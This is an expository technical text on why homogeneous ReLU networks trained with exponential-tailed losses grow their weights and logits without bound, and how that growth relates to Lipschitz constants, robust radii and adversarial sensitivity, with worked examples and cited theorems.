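# Positive homogeneity, exponential losses, growing weights and adversarial sensitivity in deep networks

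## Homogeneous networks, exponential losses and three measures of sensitivity

Very small changes to an image can make a deep neural network misclassify it, even when the network classifies the original correctly. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir still described their cause as unclear in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022).

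One common explanation of adversarial sensitivity starts from the loss, the number that training reduces. The usual loss for classifiers shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and once a network classifies its training data correctly, larger weights shrink the loss further. The weights therefore keep growing. Larger weights turn small differences between inputs into large differences between outputs, which, on this account, leaves the network open to attack. Some of these steps are theorems under stated conditions, while others depend on what one means by "sensitive".

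### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

A ReLU network alternates two operations. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and it then replaces every negative number in the result by zero. The function that does the replacing, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With $L$ layers and no added constants (biases), the whole network is

$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1 x)).$$

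The last layer has no ReLU after it. Its outputs, one raw score per class, are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the logits are $2\max(0,x_1)$ and $\max(0,x_2)$. The input $(1,1)$ then has logits 2 and 1. Suppose that the first class is the correct one.

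Softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities by $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 here. A one-hot label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other. The cross-entropy loss for such a label is $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, or 0.31 in the example. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the probabilities minus the label, here $(-0.27,\,0.27)$, as *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (2024) derives. A step against this gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the other. Because softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, the gradient is never exactly zero. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states the consequence in a theorem that, with softmax cross-entropy and one-hot labels, at least one of the optimal logits has no finite value.

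With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap $m$ between the correct logit and the other one. It equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is almost exactly $e^{-m}$ for large $m$. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 4 gives 0.018, and a gap of 16 gives about one ten-millionth. Losses of this kind have an exponential tail, and a wider gap lowers them even when the network already classifies the example well. The growth argument also assumes separable data, meaning training data that the network can classify without error. This is not much of a restriction in practice. Lyu and Li (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that good convolutional image classifiers easily fit even random labels.

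### Which networks are positively homogeneous

Lyu and Li's definition concerns what happens when one multiplies all the parameters $\theta$ of a network by the same positive number. The network is positively homogeneous of order $L$ if

$$f(c\,\theta;x)=c^L f(\theta;x)\quad\text{for all } c>0,\ \theta \text{ and } x.$$

ReLU networks can have this property because $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for positive $c$. A factor $c$ in the first layer passes through the ReLU unchanged, and each further layer contributes another factor $c$. In the example, doubling both matrices changes the hidden values from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, and the doubled second layer turns these into logits of 8 and 4. The output is four times as large and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.018, although the network classifies every input as before.

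When all the weights grow by a common factor $c$, the logits change but their order does not, so the predicted class is scale-invariant. Some layers make the logits themselves scale-invariant too. A weight-normalised layer, for example, divides its weight matrix by the norm of that matrix before using it, so $c$ cancels. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) therefore classes such layers as 0-homogeneous.

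Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and no biases are homogeneous, with an order equal to the number of layers. Leaky ReLU units shrink negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Vardi and colleagues add a case that matters for later proofs. A network of depth two with biases only in its first layer is also homogeneous of order 2, because multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies both the bias and the weighted input in the first layer by $c$, and the second layer's weights contribute another factor of $c$.

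An output bias breaks the pattern. If one adds a bias of 1 to the first logit of the example, the logits at $(1,1)$ become 3 and 1. Doubling every parameter now gives 10 and 4, where exact homogeneity would give 12 and 4. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, repair the definition by letting different parameters grow at different rates. Multiply the output bias by four and everything else by two, and the logits are 12 and 4 after all. They call a network quasi-homogeneous if some such set of rates scales the whole output uniformly, and their class takes in

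- fully connected ReLU networks with biases in every layer;
- networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that part of the signal bypasses the weights;
- networks with normalisation layers such as batch normalisation, which rescale the activations to a standard spread. The weights just before such a layer become scale-invariant, but the last layer can still enlarge the logits.

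The class includes ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Kunin and colleagues' rates matter here because only the last layer's parameters enter the norm that training implicitly keeps small.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, relax the definition in another way. They keep one common factor for all parameters but allow an error that grows more slowly than the output. The output bias above qualifies because its contribution doubles while the rest of the logit quadruples, so it has little effect when the weights are large. Fully connected networks with biases, the VGG family of image classifiers, and ResNets without batch normalisation are all near-homogeneous by this definition, and Cai and colleagues prove that their weight norm still goes to infinity once the training loss is small enough. The definition excludes normalisation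 layers and softmax attention, the core of transformer models, so results for homogeneous networks should not be assumed to hold for transformers.

### Operator norm, Lipschitz constant and robust radius

The operator norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch an input:

$$\|W\|_2=\max_{x\neq 0}\frac{\|Wx\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

For Euclidean length, this is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. In the example, it is 2 for the first layer and 1 for the second.

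The Lipschitz constant does the same for the network as a whole. It is the smallest number $K$ such that $\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2\le K\|u-v\|_2$ for all inputs $u$ and $v$; a local Lipschitz constant asks this only of inputs in a given region. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the product of the layers' operator norms bounds the constant from above:

$$K\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_L\|_2.$$

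In the example the bound is $2\times1=2$, and the network attains it when $x_1$ changes and $x_2$ does not. In larger networks the bound may far exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because the directions that one layer stretches most need not be those that the next layer stretches most. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that computing the true constant is NP-hard in general.

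At prediction time, batch normalisation divides each activation by a stored estimate of its standard deviation. This enlarges the signal when the estimate is small, so the product has to include this scaling factor. Soleymani (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proves that the Lipschitz constant of a normalised network can grow exponentially with depth even when no weight matrix has an operator norm above 1.

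The logit margin $M$ of an input is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit; for $(1,1)$ it is $2-1=1$. The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. In the example, the prediction changes across the line $2x_1=x_2$, whose nearest point to $(1,1)$ is $(0.6,\,1.2)$, so the robust radius is $1/\sqrt5$, about 0.45.

For a real network nobody can read the boundary off a formula like this, but the margin and the Lipschitz constant together give a guarantee. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, reason as follows. If the input moves by a distance $r$, the vector of logits moves by at most $Kr$. The gap between two coordinates of a vector changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the vector moves. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

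$$r<\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It is about 0.35 in the example, safely below the true 0.45.

The gap between such a certificate and the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output class depends mostly on the estimate of $K$. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this gap on a convolutional network trained without regularisation. The certificate grew about 40-fold when they replaced their computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Searching for the slope only near the input added another 13%, and the smallest adversarial perturbation their attack found was 1.8 times larger than the resulting certificate. The individual factors are approximate because these slopes are estimates from below. Still, the computed certificate was about 80 times smaller than the perturbation that fooled the network,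 so a large product of operator norms is weak evidence that a network is fragile.

### Three things called sensitivity

Authors who call a network "sensitive" may mean any of three things. The first is how fast the logits change with the input, which the Lipschitz constant bounds. The second is how fast the loss or the probabilities change with the input. For the loss, this is measured by its gradient with respect to the input. The third is how close the nearest adversarial example is, and the robust radius gives this distance to the closest misclassified input. Doubling the weights in both layers of the small network shows how differently these three measures can change.

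| Quantity | Original weights | Both layers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the logits | 2 | 8 |
| Logit margin at (1, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Length of the loss gradient at (1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Length of the loss gradient at (0.6, 1.2), on the boundary | 1.12 | 4.47 |
| Certified radius at (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Robust radius at (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The logits have become four times as sensitive, but the robust radius has not changed. The loss gradient has shrunk at the well-classified input $(1,1)$ and grown at the boundary. By the chain rule, this gradient combines the slope of the logits with the difference between the probabilities and the label. The slope has quadrupled everywhere. At $(1,1)$, however, the probability of the correct class has risen from 0.73 to 0.98, which cuts the difference from the label by a factor of 15. On the boundary, both probabilities stay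 at one half, so the difference does not change.

*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) documents the same saturation in a full-sized network, the image classifier ResNet-50. It follows 1,000 adversarial examples over 100 optimisation steps. Within a couple of steps, the network's confidence in its prediction reached 100% and stayed there. The largest logit kept rising, but the probabilities alone would not have shown this.

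This matters for testing because many attacks find adversarial examples by following the loss gradient. Where that gradient is tiny, an attack may fail even though an adversarial example lies close by, which makes the network look more robust than it is. This effect is called gradient masking, and it is why Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that a small loss gradient gives a false sense of security. A large Lipschitz constant can instead make a network look less robust than it is. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function* shows that the optimal logit function under one-hot labels has no finite Lipschitz constant, but notes that this does not by itself make a network vulnerable, since the gaps between the logits are infinite too.

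### The claim in four links

The argument from loss function to adversarial examples breaks into four separate claims.

1. Homogeneity and an exponential-tailed loss together make the weights and the logits grow for as long as training continues on separable data.
2. This growth raises the operator norms of the individual layers.
3. Larger operator norms make the network more sensitive to its input.
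4. Among all the weights that fit the training data, training selects ones that adversarial examples can easily defeat.

Link 1 concerns the length of the full parameter vector. That length could grow through one layer alone or through many small entries, so a separate link covers the operator norms of the layers. To compare networks whose parameter vectors differ in length, Lyu and Li use the normalised margin, which is the smallest logit margin on the training set divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. If $(1,1)$ is the small network's only training example, the normalised margin is $1/7$ before the doubling and $4/28 = 1/7$ after it.

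Link 4 concerns the direction of the parameter vector and would matter even if the vector's length never changed. It rests on implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), however, identifies the divergence of the vector's norm as the key step in proofs about which direction training selects.

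Researchers dispute links 3 and 4. Szegedy and colleagues suggested link 3, and *Parseval Networks* (2017) turned it into a formal relation between Lipschitz constants and robustness. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) calls the argument incomplete because rescaling a network's output changes its Lipschitz constant without changing its predictions. On link 4, Vardi and colleagues prove that training leads certain two-layer networks to fragile solutions even though robust ones exist. Lyu and Li expected the same bias towards large normalised margins to improve robustness, and in their experiments longer training made networks noticeably more robust.

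## Proofs that the weights and logits grow without bound

### Why no finite logits are optimal

Softmax gives every class a positive probability when the logits are finite, because it computes each probability from an exponential $e^{z_k}$. With a one-hot label, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is therefore never zero, so no finite logits minimise the loss. The proof of link 1 starts from this fact.

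Szegedy and colleagues pointed this out in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper on image classifiers. They warned that as the gap between the correct logit and the rest widens, the network may overfit by learning to give full probability to every training label. It may also adapt poorly, because the gradient for each logit always lies between −1 and 1, so a very wide gap takes many steps to close. Neither problem involves adversarial examples. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* credits the observation both to Szegedy and colleagues and to a 2016 work by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who used smoothed labels as a defence against adversarial examples.

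A training set contains many examples, and a step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on another. In principle the gradients could cancel at some finite set of weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, rule this out for linear classifiers. Their classifier has a single weight vector $w$. After one multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, the margin of example $n$ is $w\cdot x_n$. Let $w_*$ be any vector that separates the data, so that $w_*\cdot x_n>0$ for every $n$, and let $\ell$ be the loss as a function of the margin. The gradient of the total loss then satisfies

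$$w_*\cdot\nabla(w)=\sum_n \ell'(w\cdot x_n)\,(w_*\cdot x_n)<0,$$

because every term is a negative slope times a positive number. The gradient is therefore not zero at any finite $w$. Gradient descent with small enough steps nevertheless drives the gradient towards zero, and it can do so only by sending every margin, and with it the norm of $w$, to infinity. The result holds from any starting point. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights also diverge with more than two classes and cross-entropy.

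### How the norm grows in a deep network

In a deep network the margin is no longer a linear function of the weights, and the argument with $w_*$ fails. Homogeneity takes its place. Write $q_n$ for the margin of example $n$ as a function of all the parameters $\theta$, and take the exponential loss, so that the total training loss is $S=\sum_n e^{-q_n}$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, moves the parameters according to

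$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla S=\sum_n e^{-q_n}\,\nabla q_n.$$

Lyu and Li follow the length of $\theta$ along this path. Half the squared norm changes at the rate $\theta\cdot d\theta/dt$, which brings in the product $\theta\cdot\nabla q_n$. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives its value. If $q_n(c\,\theta)=c^L q_n(\theta)$ for all positive $c$, one can differentiate both sides with respect to $c$ and set $c=1$, and the result is $\theta\cdot\nabla q_n=L\,q_n$. The function $q=uv$, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, makes an easy check. At $u=2$ and $v=1$ its gradient is $(1,2)$, and the product with $(2,1)$ is 4, which is twice the margin of 2. The growth of the norm is therefore

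$$\frac12\,\frac{d\|\theta\|^2}{dt}=L\sum_n q_n\,e^{-q_n}.$$

Correctly classified examples have positive margins and increase the norm, while misclassified examples have negative margins and reduce it, so the norm may shrink early in training. Once the network classifies every example correctly, every term is positive and the norm can only rise. An example with margin $q$ contributes $q\,e^{-q}$, which peaks at 0.37 when $q = 1$ and falls to 0.0005 at $q = 10$.

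An increasing norm can still converge to a finite limit, so the proof needs one more step. Lyu and Li bound the sum from below by $S\log(1/S)$, because the smallest margin is at least $\log(1/S)$. Suppose that $S$ has fallen below 1 but the norm stays bounded. The margins would then be bounded too, which would keep $S$ above some positive number. Gradient flow never increases $S$, so $S$ would also stay below 1 by a fixed amount. $S\log(1/S)$ would therefore stay above a positive constant, and the squared norm would grow at no less than a constant rate forever, which contradicts the assumption that it is bounded.

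Lyu and Li extend the theorem from the exponential loss to logistic loss and cross-entropy, for which the training loss has to fall below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, instead of below 1. They define the training loss as a sum over examples, so with 50,000 training examples the average loss must be under about 0.000014. A loss below the threshold guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly and that the norm will never stop growing. The norm may well start to rise much earlier, since for the exponential loss the formula above requires only positive margins.

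Their proof for ReLU networks also covers only gradient flow, an idealised version of the training used in practice. For gradient descent with finite steps, they assume that the network's output is twice differentiable in the parameters. ReLU networks don't meet this condition, but networks that use the squaring function in place of the ReLU do.

### Why unlimited growth is slow

The smallest possible case has one weight $w$, one input equal to 1 and one positive label. The margin is $w$ itself and the loss is $e^{-w}$, so gradient flow gives

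$$\frac{dw}{dt}=e^{-w},\qquad w=\ln(1+t)\quad\text{if } w=0 \text{ at } t=0.$$

The weight is about 6.9 at $t=1{,}000$ and 13.8 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, so the second 6.9 takes 999 times as long as the first. Growth slows because its speed equals the loss, which shrinks as the weight grows. Each unit increase in the weight divides the speed by $e$, about 2.7. The loss falls quickly, as $1/(1+t)$. Soudry and colleagues prove the same rates for every linear classifier on separable data, with a norm that grows like $\log t$ and a loss that falls like $1/t$.

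For a homogeneous network of order $L$, Lyu and Li prove that

$$\|\theta\|\ \text{is of order}\ (\log t)^{1/L},\qquad \text{and the loss is of order}\ \frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}.$$

A short calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose that there is one example and that the direction of $\theta$ no longer changes. The margin is then $q=\gamma\|\theta\|^L$ for some constant $\gamma$. Putting this into the formula for the growth of the norm gives

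$$\frac{dq}{dt}=L^2\gamma^{2/L}\,q^{\,2-2/L}\,e^{-q}.$$

The exponential dominates the power of $q$, so the margin grows like $\log t$ at any depth. The norm is proportional to the $L$-th root of the margin, and the power of $q$ adds the extra logarithmic factor to the loss. When $L=1$, this factor disappears and the rates reduce to those of the linear case.

The table shows the leading terms, with all constants set to 1.

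| Training time $t$ | Logit margin | Norm, $L=1$ | Norm, $L=2$ | Norm, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 1.30 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 1.35 |

Between the first row and the second, the margin doubles at every depth, but the weights of a ten-layer network grow by only 7%, because its output scales with the tenth power of the parameter norm. The logits of a deep network can therefore grow substantially while the norm barely changes, so link 1 is easier to find in a trained network's logits than in its weights.

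Time in these formulas is the sum of the step sizes, not the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, a time of 1,000 corresponds to 100,000 steps. Growth is slow in ordinary training because the step size does not rise to make up for the shrinking gradient. Using a larger learning rate late in training removes most of the delay. Lyu and Li tried this with convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, raising the learning rate as the loss fell. After 9,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the loss was below $10^{-800}$, which corresponds to logit margins of more than 1,800.

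Soudry and colleagues' proof that the weights diverge assumes a smooth loss that keeps falling towards zero as the margin increases, but not an exponential tail. The shape of the tail determines how fast the weights grow, and an exponential tail produces rather slow growth for a loss without a finite minimiser. If the loss of the one-weight model fell like $1/w$ instead of $e^{-w}$, the weight would grow like $(3t)^{1/3}$ and would reach about 144 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, about ten times the value for the exponential loss.

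Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, for 4,000 epochs without regularisation and with a constant learning rate. They recorded the norm of the last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
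| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Each tenfold increase in training time added about 7 to the norm, as expected for logarithmic growth. The training loss matches the theory less closely. Soudry and colleagues describe it as falling roughly as $1/t$, but it fell more than 3,000-fold while training time increased 80-fold. This does not contradict their theorem, which does not cover networks in which every layer is learning. The norm had doubled long before any theorem guaranteed its growth. Lyu and Li's guarantee would require the average loss over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to fall to 0.000014. If the recorded loss is such an average, as is usual, it was still above that level at the end.

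The validation columns show that the loss on held-out images more than doubled while the network misclassified fewer of them. This is a side effect of larger weights. As the logits grow, a wrong prediction becomes more confident, and its cross-entropy increases in proportion to the gap between the logits of the wrong and correct classes. Soudry and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's validation loss eventually grows at least like $\log t$ if the direction that training approaches misclassifies even one validation example.

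### What the loss does and what homogeneity does

The growth depends on both the loss and homogeneity. The exponential loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. Homogeneity means that multiplying all the layers by the same factor can enlarge the margin without changing any predicted class. A homogeneous network trained with a squared loss can be rescaled in the same way, but doing so doesn't lower the loss once the network fits the data, so nothing pushes its weights to infinity.

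The opposite combination still diverges. Consider a network whose hidden layers use the hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Multiplying the hidden weights by a constant distorts the hidden values and may change the predictions, so the network is not homogeneous. Its logits are nevertheless a matrix $V$ times the last hidden values, and doubling $V$ doubles every logit. Euler's theorem applies to $V$ alone, with order 1, and under gradient flow with the exponential loss it gives

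$$\frac12\,\frac{d\|V\|^2}{dt}=\sum_n q_n\,e^{-q_n},$$

even while the hidden layers continue to learn. Once the total loss is below 1, $V$ cannot stay bounded. If it did, the margins would stay bounded as well, because the hidden values never leave the interval from −1 to 1, and the contradiction from the homogeneous case would follow again.

When the last hidden layer has stopped changing and its values are linearly separable, Soudry and colleagues' linear theorem applies directly to $V$, so every logit margin goes to infinity. Soudry and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation brings networks approximately into this situation. They also prove a version for any one layer of a ReLU network. It requires that training changes only that layer, that the loss goes to zero, and that the ReLUs eventually stop switching between zero and positive values. The output is then a linear function of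 that layer's weights, so the linear theorem applies.

A last layer that is free to grow is therefore enough for the logits to grow. Homogeneity matters more for showing that the other layers grow too, and it changes the rate. With a fixed hidden layer, all of the logarithmic growth in the margin must come from $V$. When all $L$ layers can grow together, each needs to grow less to produce the same increase in the logits.

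### Networks that are not exactly homogeneous

Cai and colleagues carry the argument for the whole parameter vector over to their near-homogeneous networks. They express the permitted error through Euler's theorem. A network $f$ is near-homogeneous of order $M$ if

$$|\theta\cdot\nabla f-M f|\le p'(\|\theta\|),$$

where $p'$ is the derivative of a polynomial $p$ of degree at most $M$, together with limits on how fast the output and its gradient may grow. The network $f=uv+b$, with two weights and an output bias, has $M=2$. Here $\theta\cdot\nabla f$ is $2uv+b$ and $2f$ is $2uv+2b$, so the error is the size of $b$, which is never more than $\|\theta\|$.

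With this error, each example contributes at least $e^{-q_n}(M q_n-p'(\|\theta\|))$ to the growth of the norm. A positive margin is no longer enough to guarantee growth, because the margin $q_n$ must exceed the error divided by $M$. The error grows at most like $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$, but the margins can grow like $\|\theta\|^M$, so this condition becomes easier to meet as the weights grow.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a condition on the loss. The average training loss over $n$ examples must at some point drop below $e^{-p_a(\|\theta\|)}/n$, where $p_a$ is a polynomial that they construct from $p$. For an exactly homogeneous network, $p_a$ is zero, and the condition reduces to Lyu and Li's requirement that the total loss be below 1. They prove that once the condition holds, it continues to hold throughout gradient flow. The norm then grows like $(\log t)^{1/M}$ and the loss falls like $1/(t(\log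 t)^{2-2/M})$, as in the homogeneous case. Cai and colleagues obtain corresponding results for gradient descent, even with large steps, under further technical conditions.

This applies to a given network only if training reaches the required loss. Cai and colleagues show that, except in degenerate cases, suitable parameters exist for any near-homogeneous network that can separate the data. They also prove that gradient flow finds such parameters for a two-layer network with residual connections that starts from zero, but this remains an assumption for deeper networks.

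This theorem does not cover transformers, but the formula for the last layer does not depend on what the hidden layers compute. It therefore applies to a transformer trained with the exponential loss if the final matrix is an ordinary layer of weights not shared with the rest of the network. In that case, the formula shows only that the final matrix grows while all the margins are positive, not how the layers below it behave.

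### What stops the growth

Weight decay adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which subtracts $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ from the growth rate of half the squared norm. The examples' contribution to that rate shrinks exponentially as the margins increase, while the penalty's contribution gets larger, so the two must balance at some finite norm. In the one-weight model they balance where $e^{-w}=\lambda w$, which gives a weight of 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 7.2 for $\lambda=0.0001$. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker therefore only about doubles the final weight. Even weak weight decay bounds the weights, but a training run may end long before they reach the bound.

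A squared loss has a finite target. If the one-weight model has to output 1, the loss is $(w-1)^2$ and training stops at $w=1$, since any larger weight would raise the loss. Soudry and colleagues contrast squared loss with logistic loss. For linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero weights, converges to the smallest-norm solution that fits the data.

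Szegedy and colleagues proposed label smoothing as a remedy for the growing gap between the logits. It keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the target, taking a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the one-hot label and spreading it evenly over all $K$ classes. *On Dissipativity of Cross-Entropy Loss in Training ResNets* (2024) describes the result as a target that softmax can reach. Szegedy and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.1$ with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the target was 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by the logarithm of the ratio of these targets, $\ln 9001$, or about 9.1, and a wider gap increases the loss.

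Only the gaps between logits matter here, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Another method, logit squeezing, penalises the squared length of the logit vector and so determines the logits themselves. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function* proves that the optimal logits are finite under this penalty too.

A network can bound its logits by passing them through a hyperbolic tangent, multiplied by a constant, just before softmax. The same paper proves that the optimal logits are then finite, but that the optimal inputs to the hyperbolic tangent are infinite, because the function approaches its bounds without reaching them. The weights that produce those inputs therefore still have no finite optimum.

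### Inputs that occur with different labels

The growth can also stop without any change to the training method if the data contain the same input with different labels. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function* excludes this case by assuming, in its theorem on infinite logits, that equal inputs have equal labels. This assumption is reasonable for a set of images in which each picture appears once.

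Suppose instead that an input occurs ten times, nine times with label A and once with label B. Each of the ten labels is one-hot, but the network has to give the same answer all ten times, so its total loss depends on the average label, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the target distribution. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives this by splitting the cross-entropy into two parts. The first is the entropy of the target, which the network cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between target and prediction that is zero only when the two agree. The best logit gap $m$ therefore satisfies

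$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=0.9,\qquad m=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.2.$$

The average loss at this point is 0.33, its minimum. A wider gap would reduce the total loss on the nine A's by less than it would increase the loss on the single B. Label smoothing has the same effect because it deliberately adds the kind of disagreement that this data already contains.

Such data are not separable, so the theorems of Soudry and colleagues and of Lyu and Li no longer apply to the training set as a whole, but some weights may still diverge. For example, a linear classifier with two weights could be trained on the input $(1,0)$, which has the 90/10 split, and the input $(0,1)$, which always has label A. The loss is then a sum of two terms, one for each weight. The first weight converges to $\ln 9$, while the second grows like $\log t$ without bound. Soudry and colleagues credit Ji and Telgarsky (2018)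 with an analysis of data that are not separable but for which the weights still diverge.

This qualification matters most for language models that learn by next-token prediction. Such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Each label is one-hot because it is the token that actually followed, but the same stretch of text can occur many times with different continuations. If "much" follows "thank you very" in 90% of cases in the training text and "kindly" in the other 10%, the optimal gap between their logits is again 2.2. When a stretch of text has several plausible continuations like this, a finite gap between their logits minimises the loss.

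The argument still applies in part to these models. If a token never follows "thank you very" in the training text, lowering its logit after that phrase always reduces the training loss a little further. Long passages also tend to occur only once, so each has a single continuation in the data, and a model that can memorise the passage gains from a wider logit gap at every repetition. How far the argument applies therefore depends on how often training repeats the same text. A model trained on each passage once is in effect always predicting new text. Its expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies of the language, so wherever several continuations are possible, the best logit gaps between them are finite. Repeated training on a fixed set of passages brings the model closer to the image classifiers of the theorems, in which every input has a single label and widening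 the gap always lowers the loss.

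## How the growth spreads to the operator norm of each layer

### Large logits need a large product of norms

The product of operator norms that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant also limits the size of its logits. A ReLU network without biases maps the zero input to zero, so its output vector is no longer than this product times the length of the input $x$. A single logit is one entry of that vector and cannot exceed its length, which gives

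$$|f_k(x)|\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_L\|_2\,\|x\|.$$

For an input of length 1, a logit of 20 requires the product of the layers' operator norms to be at least 20. If three layers have equal norms, each norm must be at least 2.71, the cube root of 20. With ten layers of equal norm, the minimum is 1.35. The logit margin is at most $\sqrt2$ times the product, so the product must grow without limit as the margins do.

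The product required at any given moment depends on the length of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each is around 0.5 in size, the image has a length of about 28. A logit of 20 then requires a product of only 0.72, so moderately large logits can occur even when the operator norms are small.

The bound also doesn't determine which layer grows. The logit could reach 20 if the last layer had operator norm 20 and the first two stayed at 1.

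### Why the layers grow together

Gradient flow rules out this lopsided growth. A bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous of order 1 in each layer separately, because doubling one weight matrix doubles the logits. Euler's theorem therefore applies to each layer just as it did to the last layer $V$ in the previous section, and with the exponential loss it gives

$$\frac12\,\frac{d\|W_l\|_F^2}{dt}=\sum_n q_n\,e^{-q_n}\qquad\text{for every layer } l.$$

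Here $\|W_l\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The right-hand side does not depend on $l$, so the squared norms of all the layers rise by the same amount and the differences between them stay constant.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves this for any differentiable loss and for convolutional as well as fully connected networks. It also proves that, for each hidden neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. This is because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. The loss is flat along this direction, so gradient flow never moves along it.

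A constant difference matters less as the weights grow. For example, if the two-weight network $q=uv$ starts from $u=2$ and $v=1$, the difference $u^2-v^2$ stays at 3. When the margin reaches 20, $u$ is 4.64 and $v$ is 4.31, so their ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.08.

Du and colleagues checked the prediction on a three-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent with a squared loss. In one run they drew all the weights from the same distribution, so the larger matrices started with larger norms. The layers' squared norms were about 10, 1 and 0.1 at the start, and 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5 after 10,000 steps. The difference between the first two layers stayed close to its initial value of 9. It changed slightly because gradient descent takes finite steps, and the theorem covers only gradient flow. Weight decay would shrink the differences between the layers' squared norms exponentially over time.

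All this concerns Frobenius norms, while the product bound uses operator norms. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, and the number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Hence

$$\frac{\|W\|_F}{\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}(W)}}\le\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_F.$$

Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, use the left-hand inequality to argue that a growing Frobenius norm forces the operator norm to grow too. In a 100-by-100 layer, the operator norm is at least a tenth of the Frobenius norm. This completes link 2 for bias-free ReLU networks under gradient flow. Once the training loss is below Lyu and Li's threshold, the norm of the whole parameter vector goes to infinity. Every layer's squared Frobenius norm grows by the same amount, so every layer's operator norm also goes to infinity.

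### Alignment in deep linear networks

The factor $\sqrt{\operatorname{rank}(W)}$ still allows a wide range of operator norms. A 100-by-100 layer with a Frobenius norm of 50 could have an operator norm anywhere between 5 and 50. The value depends on whether the growth goes into one singular value or spreads over many.

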